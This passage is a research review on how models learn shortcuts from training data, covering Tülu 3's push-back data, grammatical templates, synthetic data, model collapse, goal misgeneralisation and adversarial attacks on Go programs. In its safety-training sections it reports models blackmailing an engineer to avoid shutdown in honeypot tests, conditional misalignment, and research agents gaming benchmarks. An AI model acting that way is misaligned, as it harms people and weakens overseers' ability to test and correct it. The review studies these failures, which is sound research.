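One dataset in Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers reject the claim. Rejecting the claim was always right for training questions of this form, so the model could answer them correctly without knowing who invented what. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in this format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

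The team varied the number of these rejections in the training data, along with the number of new examples in which the invention was real and the answer accepted it. Removing the rejections reduced the error, and so did adding acceptances. With 250 rejections and no acceptances, the format always predicts rejection. Adding 250 acceptances means the format no longer helps predict the answer, so the model has to use what it learned about the inventor.

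Unlike importance weighting, balancing adds the exceptions that the original data lacked. The model also kept the intended behaviour, since every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. It may therefore have learned little that it needed from the original 250 examples.

Removing the entire push-back dataset further lowered the rejection of true inventions, so examples in other formats had also contributed to the problem. A developer who balanced only the invention questions would miss their effect.

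In a more harmless case, Tülu 3 often ended mathematical solutions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of the examples whose prompts have two numbered parts. When the team deleted it from all the examples, the retrained model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model used it more often if more of the examples contained it. The model had learned how often to use the phrase, so even partly rebalancing the data helped.

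The remedy can work only if someone has found the cue. It is also less certain to work for finished models, because the retraining experiments did not include the later reinforcement learning.

### Grammatical templates

The cues in Tülu 3 are mostly words and formats that a person could find by searching. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines a less visible cue, the grammar of the sentence. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense sentence "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both have the template adverb, verb, name, verb. If most geography questions share a template, a model might learn to give a place name whenever it meets that template.

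To test this, the researchers created a dataset in which each kind of fact had its own template. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database based on Wikipedia, covering 17 kinds of fact about places, people, organisations and creative works. All the templates used vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words would not reveal the subject. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2, on the 21,606 examples.

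The tests asked for the same facts in five ways. The researchers kept the training wording, replaced key words with synonyms, replaced them with antonyms, filled the template with random words, or paraphrased the prompt with different grammar. They also tried each version with a template belonging to another kind of fact. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Model | Template | Same wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
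|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Its own | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | Another's | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | Its own | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Another's | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | Its own | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | Another's | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Changing the template roughly halved accuracy at every model size, while using antonyms to reverse the meaning made almost no difference if the template stayed the same. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the link between grammar and subject matter, and that making the models larger did not fix this.

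With random words, the models' accuracy fell to between 0.13 and 0.24. They should have kept most of their accuracy if grammar alone had been enough, so they probably also relied on some of the words in each template.

The vague wording also means that the template may have been the only sign of which fact should complete a prompt. A statement that a writer has "a fundamental association with" something could end with a country, a language or a profession. Using the template to choose between them would have been a reasonable thing to learn from the training data. The experiment clearly shows that models can learn such a link, but the link was unusually useful in this dataset.

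Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection that builds fine-tuning prompts from a fixed set of templates. For classifying the sentiment of tweets, they split the templates into two groups for each model: those with which it had answered correctly in their original wording, and those with which it had not. When words were replaced with synonyms, OLMo 2 had an accuracy of 0.85 with the first group and 0.48 with the second, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, a template that was simply confusing would go into the second group and would probably stay confusing with synonyms, so some of the difference would occur without any grammatical cue. OpenAI has also never confirmed that it trained GPT-4o on FlanV2.

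The proposed remedy, which the paper does not test, is to use varied grammatical templates within each subject area. The invention experiment suggests that this would help, since any one template would be a weaker guide to the subject. Using the same templates across several subjects should help more directly, because training would then include cases where the kind of answer expected from a template is wrong.

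### Safety training that resembles the test

The same problem can affect safety training. Developers often test a model with honeypots, invented scenarios that give it an opportunity to do harm. In one well-known example, a model that manages a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. When a model fails such a test, an obvious response is to train it on many similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well.

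*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote tens of thousands of scenarios resembling three honeypot tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful action. The model's average rate of harmful behaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

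The answers in those transcripts often ignored the opportunity to do harm. The team therefore generated new answers with an added instruction to think about ethics and transparency, then removed the instruction before training. The new answers explained why the harmful option was wrong, and training on the best set of them lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

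Training on honeypots did not reduce harmful behaviour in Anthropic's broader automated audits, which use many other kinds of situation. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the developer loses a test that would have revealed a problem, while most of the problem remains.

Two commercial models provide some evidence outside the experiment. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both released in 2025, partly on scenarios like these. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which had no such training. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the scenarios.

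The test score now gives little information about a model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases, whereas every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. The score is the same for Haiku 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, and for later models that were not.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows more directly that good behaviour can depend on a cue. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model gave almost no harmful answers to the eight standard test questions. When the researchers added an instruction that set up a coding task like those in the insecure data, it again gave a substantial number of harmful answers to two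 of the eight. The later training had changed the model's behaviour more in ordinary conversation than in the context where it had learned the bad behaviour.

### Which safety data carried over

Anthropic's most efficient dataset was very different from the tests. In these "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no tools and nothing at stake for itself. Training on 3 million tokens of them improved the honeypot results as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did better in the broader audits than models trained on either amount of honeypot data.

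| Training data | Tokens | Harmful behaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

A model trained on honeypots might learn to refuse when a prompt contains their typical features, such as a strong goal and a convenient secret in someone's email. The advice conversations lack these features, so a model cannot learn that cue from them.

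But using different scenarios was not enough by itself. Claude drafted each answer in the advice data and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, close to the starting rate. The team did not report giving the honeypot answers the same final rewrite, so part of the advice data's advantage may come from better answers.

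Anthropic also found a remedy that resembles balancing. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the honeypots gave the model tools such as email. The team added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to some of the conversations. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster during reinforcement learning. The effect was small but significant and fits the idea that the absence of tools had become a cue for safe behaviour.

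OpenAI has reported broader transfer. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the company replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

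The new model did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests of safety and helpfulness, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues report 30 statistically significant improvements and three significant declines. To check whether the gains came only from overlap in subject matter, they trained another model with only health conversations in the 5%. It improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in programming tasks. A model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

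This is stronger evidence of transfer than a single honeypot, because the tests had different formats, authors and scoring methods. However, many of the tests are internal to OpenAI. The experiment shows that training on varied data can transfer, but it did not include a version trained on test-like scenarios, so it does not measure how much worse narrow data would have been.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to making that comparison. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Each method aimed to improve three to five benchmarks at once, without access to their test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, and combined these shares with a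 geometric mean:

**score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)**

If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks and none on a fourth, the arithmetic mean is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. A method scored by the geometric mean therefore cannot succeed by exploiting the peculiarities of one test. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

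Chen and colleagues also had to guard against overfitting by the agents. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. In some of those runs, the agent had built training data to imitate a benchmark.

Even a varied set of tests covers only the failures that someone thought to include. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that employees using a model built for long tasks had encountered new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

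### Explaining the principle before the examples

If good examples fit more than one rule, developers could try to teach the intended rule first. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) did this by training models on documents that discuss the intended values, between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one experiment, two copies of a model were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

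They then applied the method to honeypots in which the model handles company email. The fine-tuning data consisted of simple conversations with one question and one answer each. Adding the documents reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. With fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%. With enough of that data, the second model's rate matched the one achieved with the documents.

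Training on documents alone may have much less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment from March 2026 on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The documents had the expected effect on answers to closely related multiple-choice questions. In realistic conversations, the first two copies mostly scored about the same, and on tasks with tools, the three copies did not differ significantly.

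Li and colleagues followed the documents with examples of the intended behaviour and OpenAI did not, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how far the method depends on those examples. Their models chose crews for fictional trading ships. The documents described a charter of seven rules, and in the fine-tuning examples the crew chosen by following the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

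The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases in which the right answer was the profitable crew instead of the one the charter required. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and related material. So few examples could have this much effect because the other 8,028 fit both rules equally well. The 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between the rules, and they all favoured profit.

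The documents also helped only partly with rules that the examples never demonstrated. In a separate experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. On the other two, the charter documents raised the largest model's success rate from 19% to 53% and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

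Baines and colleagues also asked the models about the charter in ordinary conversation. The model that now usually chose profit described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that complied with it, so a developer who relied on such questions would have missed the change.

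## Repeated patterns in machine-generated training data

Claude drafted the answers in Anthropic's difficult-advice data. Developers also use language models to write pretraining text, such as textbook chapters, exam problems and rewritten web pages. A model can produce millions of examples cheaply, but they may all come from a handful of prompts. Any repeated pattern can then become a cue, as formal English did in Tülu 3's coding data.

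### How generation narrows variety

Each step in a typical pipeline for generating training data can reduce the data's variety. The developer fills in a prompt template with a topic or a source document, sends it to a generating model, filters the results and adds what is left to a training set.

The template fixes the form of the output. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model write textbooks based on keywords drawn at random from web pages. They varied the intended audience to encourage diversity, but every result was still a textbook, with chapters averaging about 450 tokens.

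The generating model then favours its most probable wordings. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written τ, which changes how often the model picks a token with probability p:

**chance of picking the token ∝ p^(1/τ)**

At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, the model chooses tokens according to its own probabilities. If two options for the next token have probabilities of 80% and 20%, it picks the likelier one 86% of the time at τ = 0.75 and 75% of the time at τ = 1.25. The effect builds up over a passage, so with ten such choices, the share of passages that take the likelier option every time rises from 11% at τ = 1 to 23% at τ = 0.75.

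Filters remove output that looks unusual. For example, Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, discarded any output from which a simple program could not extract the two sentences they needed. A filter that checks answers for correctness can also narrow the data, because it keeps more of the problems that the generating model usually answers correctly. The developer then decides how much of the output to use, and one template may supply most of the training examples on a subject.

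Training a model on another model's output can cause three problems. The examples may share a format that the new model treats as part of the task. They may contain the generating model's errors. If developers train each new model on the output of the last, rare kinds of examples may disappear from the data, which researchers call model collapse. Fact-checking the examples helps with errors but not with the repeated format, since a correct answer passes the check whatever its format.

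### Answers that follow a template

*Unveiling the Flaws*, a 2024 paper on question-answer pairs by Jie Chen and colleagues, called the format problem "pattern overfitting". According to Zhang and Pavlick's summary, the uniform format of generated data can make a model worse at following instructions. The paper proposed correcting this through unlearning, further training that makes the overfitted patterns less probable.

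*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Russian search company Yandex, describes how the company tried adding question-answer pairs to the pretraining data. The pairs came from existing Yandex models that answered search queries using retrieved web pages. Answers about people's ages followed a template. They gave the age and date of birth for a living person, and the age and dates of birth and death for a dead person, although the question asked only for the age.

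Yandex then asked the trained model how old various writers were. Some prompts began with one or more demonstrations, which are example questions with answers. The table shows the results for Mikhail Lermontov, who died in 1841, and Viktor Pelevin, who is alive:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Lermontov | Pelevin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years (1814–1841) | 63 years (born in 1962) |
| Pushkin's year of birth | 1814 | 63 years |
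| Pushkin's years of birth and death | 1814–1841 | 63 years |
| Examples without dates | 26 years | 63 years |

The model reproduced the template when it was given no demonstration. When the demonstration contained dates, it gave dates instead of an age for dead writers but still gave ages for living ones. Every answer in the table is accurate about the writer, but two do not answer the question.

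Language models often imitate demonstrations, so the template may not be the whole explanation. When Yandex rewrote the question-answer pairs in different styles and contexts and trained the model again, the problem disappeared on the examples tested, which is better evidence that the template contributed. Yandex gives only a few examples and no error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

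The same report describes a more damaging format problem. To train the model on long inputs, Yandex generated questions about supplied documents that always contained the answer, so the model came to rely too heavily on such documents. When Yandex added irrelevant documents to factual questions, scores fell by 30–40% relative to the same questions without documents, even though scores on standard long-input benchmarks had improved. Adding training examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. This balanced the data in the same way as adding real inventions to Tülu 3's data.

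A held-out sample of generated data would contain the same templates, so it would not reveal such problems. Yandex found that held-out loss was a poor guide to benchmark performance even for its whole corpus, which mixes natural and generated text. Ranking models by loss on held-out training documents gave only 42% agreement with ranking them by benchmark scores. Loss on selected sets of code, benchmark data and web pages gave 87% to 94% agreement. However, Yandex had picked the code set for its agreement with programming benchmarks, which partly explains that set's high figure.

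### Errors copied from the generator

In another of Yandex's examples, the training data contained an ambiguous Russian question about crows laying eggs. The question could have been about the number of eggs, the time they take to hatch or the breeding season. The generated answer was that a crow lays four to six eggs between late March and May. Yandex later asked the trained model a similarly worded question meant to be about hatching time, and the model replied that a crow lays four to six eggs.

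The model had learned the hatching time. After two unrelated demonstrations, it interpreted the question correctly and answered 18 to 19 days. The generating model had chosen one interpretation of an ambiguous question, and the new model had learned to associate the wording with that interpretation. Fact-checking the training answer would not have revealed the problem, because the answer contained no factual error.

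Falsehoods are easier to define, and sometimes easier to catch. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) warns that models trained on generated data with false content may generalise poorly to real use. The risk is obvious in legal text. One of Yandex's base models could correctly reproduce Russian legal provisions from their article numbers only 6% of the time. When the company generated legal training data, it therefore checked citations, removed incorrect ones and excluded laws no longer in force. In a small training run, the new legal data raised the score on a test written by legal experts by 5 percentage points. The data also included newly collected laws, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the checking.

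### Losing rare cases over repeated generations

Even a generating model with no errors and no fixed format can lose rare cases by chance. Suppose a kind of example makes up a share p of its output, and a developer generates n examples. The chance that none of them is of this kind is:

**chance of losing the case = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)**

If a rare case would appear once on average in a model-generated dataset, the chance that it is missing entirely is 37%. If it would appear five times on average, the chance is 0.7%. A larger dataset makes any particular case less likely to be missing, but language has many cases that are rarer still. A model trained only on the generated dataset never sees the missing cases, so it is unlikely to produce them in training data for the next model.

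Low temperatures make the loss systematic. In the earlier example with two options, suppose each model learns the exact frequencies in the previous model's output and generates at τ = 0.75. After five generations, the less common option falls from 20% to 0.3%. Adding natural text in each generation slows or stops the decline because it keeps reintroducing the less common option.

According to Kang and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues formalised model collapse in 2023 as an effect of repeated training on generated data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) went further, reporting that generated data could cause collapse even if it made up as little as 1% of the training set. Kang and colleagues point out that this experiment used a small model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories, and that the theory relies on simplified models such as regression.

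Machine-written pages are now mixed into the public web, so developers cannot avoid the issue just by not generating text themselves. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that nobody can be certain where an individual example came from, which makes generated text hard to filter out. But it also notes that earlier researchers found ways to reduce the risk, or even turn it into an improvement, by choosing more carefully which generated data to add and how to train on it.

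### Experiments that looked for the harm

Zhang and Pavlick tested whether generated data worsens a model's known weaknesses. They used the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, tend to predict that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. That shortcut fails for "The judge thanked the singer" and "The singer thanked the judge". A separate test called HANS contains many such cases.

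The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write new examples in the style of MultiNLI. They fine-tuned other copies to classify MultiNLI examples, using between 0 and 391,722 real ones, and then trained each of these copies further on up to 73,080 generated examples or the same number of real ones. They expected the generated examples to raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS.

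Accuracy on HANS clearly fell only for the model that had started with 20,000 real examples. It also fell for the model that had started with all the real examples, but too unevenly to be conclusive. On MultiNLI, enough generated data helped about as much as real data. On HANS, real data usually helped more or did less harm, so generated data had some disadvantage, but a smaller one than the researchers had predicted.

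Their counts of the examples suggest why. Word overlap was more than twice as common in the generated data as in the real data, but it went with a yes answer in 90% of the real cases and 92% of the generated ones, so it was hardly a more reliable cue. Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set from the generated examples, in which all the yes examples had overlap and none of the others did. Training on this set pushed accuracy towards zero on the HANS cases where overlap is misleading. Generated data can therefore do severe harm if it strengthens a cue enough, but the model that generated this data mostly preserved the existing bias. That model had learned from hundreds of thousands of real examples, so this result is weak evidence about data generated from a fixed prompt template.

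Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, used no template. They gave pretrained models only a start-of-text marker and let them write whatever came next. They then fine-tuned models for 40 passes over about 5 million tokens of this output, without checking its quality or correctness. Earlier work on model collapse suggests this should make a model worse.

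The smallest model in the experiment, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code when it trained on its own output, though some of the gain in mathematics faded with more training. Training on the same amount of ordinary text did not produce these gains and steadily lowered its coding score. Llama 3.2, which has a billion parameters, improved slightly on multiple-choice tests when it trained on its own output, but it did not improve in mathematics and became substantially worse at coding. Ordinary text also lowered its coding score, so the loss was not specific to generated data.

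The source of the text also mattered. Qwen2.5 gained most from its own output, less from that of a larger Qwen2.5, and least from that of the newer and more capable Qwen3. Text from Llama often made it worse. Alemohammad and colleagues tested two simple explanations, but neither accounted for these differences. Text that resembled the mathematics test gave the same gains on it as text that did not. The model being trained could also assign almost equal probability to text from Qwen2.5 and Llama, even when the two had opposite effects. The researchers suggest that related models produce text with a more compatible structure, but they did not measure this directly. A similar question arose in dataset distillation about whether artificial images suit only one network.

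In separate experiments, training two Pythia models on their own output reduced memorisation. Alemohammad and colleagues gave each model the openings of 40,000 passages from its pretraining data and counted how many it continued word for word. At the higher of two learning rates, the larger model's count fell from about 540 to 34 for ordinary text and from about 2,660 to 1,390 for code, while its scores on reasoning and common-sense tests held steady or improved. The researchers present this as a benefit, since memorised text can contain private information. But exact passages are also a kind of rare case, and the tests did not measure whether the models had also lost rare facts.

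Neither experiment trained a series of models on each other's output, so neither tests collapse over many generations. They show that one round of training on generated data does not necessarily cause the expected harm.

### Rewriting the same facts in several styles

Generated data can also add variety if developers use it to express the same information in different ways. Yandex tested this on encyclopedia pages that it knew contained the answers to one of its factual benchmarks. It compared training on repeated copies of the original pages, question-answer pairs based on them, rewrites of them, and combinations of these. One rewrite presented a passage about the founding of Saint Petersburg in the style of an old chronicle, and another presented it as a tour guide's speech on a riverboat.

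| Training text | Benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5 |
| Question-answer pairs | 59.6 |
| Rewrites | 61.8 |
| Original pages and questions | 62.7 |
| Original pages and rewrites | 64.1 |
| Original pages, questions and rewrites | 66.4 |

Question-answer pairs alone were no better than repetition, but they helped when combined with the original pages. All three together did best. Because the pages were known to contain the answers, the experiment measures how well a model learns facts it has been shown. It is also a better test of varied rewriting than *Benchmark Shadows*, which put most text into a few common forms.

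Yandex at first rewrote only its most useful sources, but the expected gains did not appear in longer training runs with much more text. The company attributed this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the data. It then generated new versions of about 30% of its factual web pages, which raised the score on a harder factual benchmark by about 3 points in a short run.

Yandex applied all 19 of its mathematics formats, including school problems, lecture notes and debates, to about a tenth of its mathematical web pages. After the same fine-tuning, models trained with this data scored 3 to 10 points higher on every mathematics benchmark. Yandex did not compare this data with the same amount of text in a single format, so some of the gain may come from the extra mathematical text.

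*BeyondWeb* (2025) compared varied and fixed methods of generation more directly. Varied methods kept improving models throughout long training runs and significantly outperformed fixed ones, including in billion-parameter models trained for about 50 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power. A lack of variety should matter most in such long runs, because the model has had time to learn whatever it can from the repeated format.

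### How much generated text to mix in

Kang and colleagues varied the share of generated text in pretraining data. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured loss on varied natural text. For the main experiments, they used a 7-billion-parameter model to produce three kinds of data: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbooks. They mixed each kind with unfiltered web text.

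| Generated text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share in a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prose | No significant improvement | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | No significant improvement | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Textbooks | Notably worse | Often under 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |

With enough training data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The proportion mattered more for textbooks. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% did worse than web text.

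The 30% figure may be an estimate between tested values, because the shares that Kang and colleagues list for their detailed search jump from 20% to 50%, although their main experiment did test 33%. The speed-up also depends on comparing against unfiltered web text, since rewriting a messy page also cleans it. The Apple team found that filtering alone could cut the computation needed several-fold, so developers who already filter their text may gain less from rewriting it.

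A larger generating model did not ensure better training data. Kang and colleagues also rewrote pages with Llama 3 models of three sizes. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model gave better results than text from the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model was no better for pages rewritten as questions and answers and consistently worse for those rewritten as clear prose. They suggest that less diverse output or quirks of style could be responsible.

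Generated text used slightly fewer distinct words than web text, as the theory of model collapse predicts. But web text did not give the best results, even though its word frequencies were also closest to those of the tests. This is evidence that the gains did not come from matching the tests' word use, the property that Kim and colleagues' filter optimised. It also suggests that losing some variety can be worthwhile if the text is clearer, at least when most of the mixture is natural.

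Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse in their results for textbooks but not for rewritten pages. A simpler possible explanation for the textbook results is that textbooks differ from most of the natural text in the tests. Such a distribution gap would appear even if no rare cases had been lost. The study covers one round of generation and measures only loss, so it cannot show whether a model had learned an answer template like the one in Yandex's data.

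## Reinforcement learning in games and on tasks with checkable answers

The fine-tuning and pretraining datasets described so far existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies only the tasks and the scoring rule, and the model's own attempts provide the rest of the data. What the model practises therefore depends partly on what it already does. It gets no data on approaches it never tries, and it learns little about alternatives if it always succeeds the same way.

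Researchers first studied the consequences in games, where a program can easily generate new tasks and success is easy to measure. They usually call a model that plays a game an agent.

### How many levels an agent needs

The most common early benchmarks tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, which showed little about whether they could play others. To test this, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program can generate as many levels as the researchers want.

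They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, with the same total amount of play each time. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents solved, for a small network and a deeper one:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
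| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The new levels came from the same generator, so the difference between the columns is a sampling gap, and training on more levels closed it. The number of levels needed varied by game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those mazes but only 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes.

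Cobbe and colleagues found that making agents act randomly some of the time improved their results on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting they tested. This is probably because random moves take an agent off routes it has memorised, so its own play produces more varied training data.

Results on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, confirmed the pattern. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each level available only after the agent had completed the previous one. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost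 nothing about the game in general.

A fixed level order makes the training data very uneven. An agent that passes each level 80% of the time would play the first level in every attempt but reach the twentieth in only 1.4% of them.

### Running right instead of seeking the coin

CoinRun's generator varied the layout of each level but always put the coin at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

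Running right earns the full reward on every level from the standard generator, so training on more of these levels could not have prevented this error. Testing on held-out levels from the same generator would not have revealed it either, because the error appears only when the distribution of levels changes.

Even a test with moved coins can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent running right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same failure, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at staying alive.

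Langosco and colleagues' agents ignored the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, in which agents ignored the coin, and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

Other games needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. It learned to go to the corner, and it kept relying on location until they had made the area where the cheese could appear quite large. In a third game, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The rewarded object in training was always both yellow and a line, so either choice was consistent with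 the data.

An agent can learn to pursue a cue that does not match the reward perfectly. In a fourth game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of the keys.

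### Blind spots in Go programs

In self-play, an agent trains on games against itself, so it chooses the moves for both sides. The best-known successes are in Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to explore how the game might continue. The network learns to predict the move that the search favours and the winner of the game.

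Positions that KataGo's style of play avoids will be rare in its training data. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such positions by training a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against a version much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

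The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The strategy also worked against other leading programs.

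KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost almost every game. But after further training against a defended version of KataGo, it won 47% of games by using a slightly different ring.

Later work has made the problem look harder to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

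- **More ring positions.** By May 2024, the developer had seeded a larger share of games, with more kinds of position. A new adversary still won 56% of games, even though KataGo considered 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained a defender and an adversary in turn, with 18% of the defender's games against the latest adversary. A separate adversary then beat the final defender in 81% of games at a lower search setting, using less than 5% of the defender's computation.
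- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It had the same weakness.

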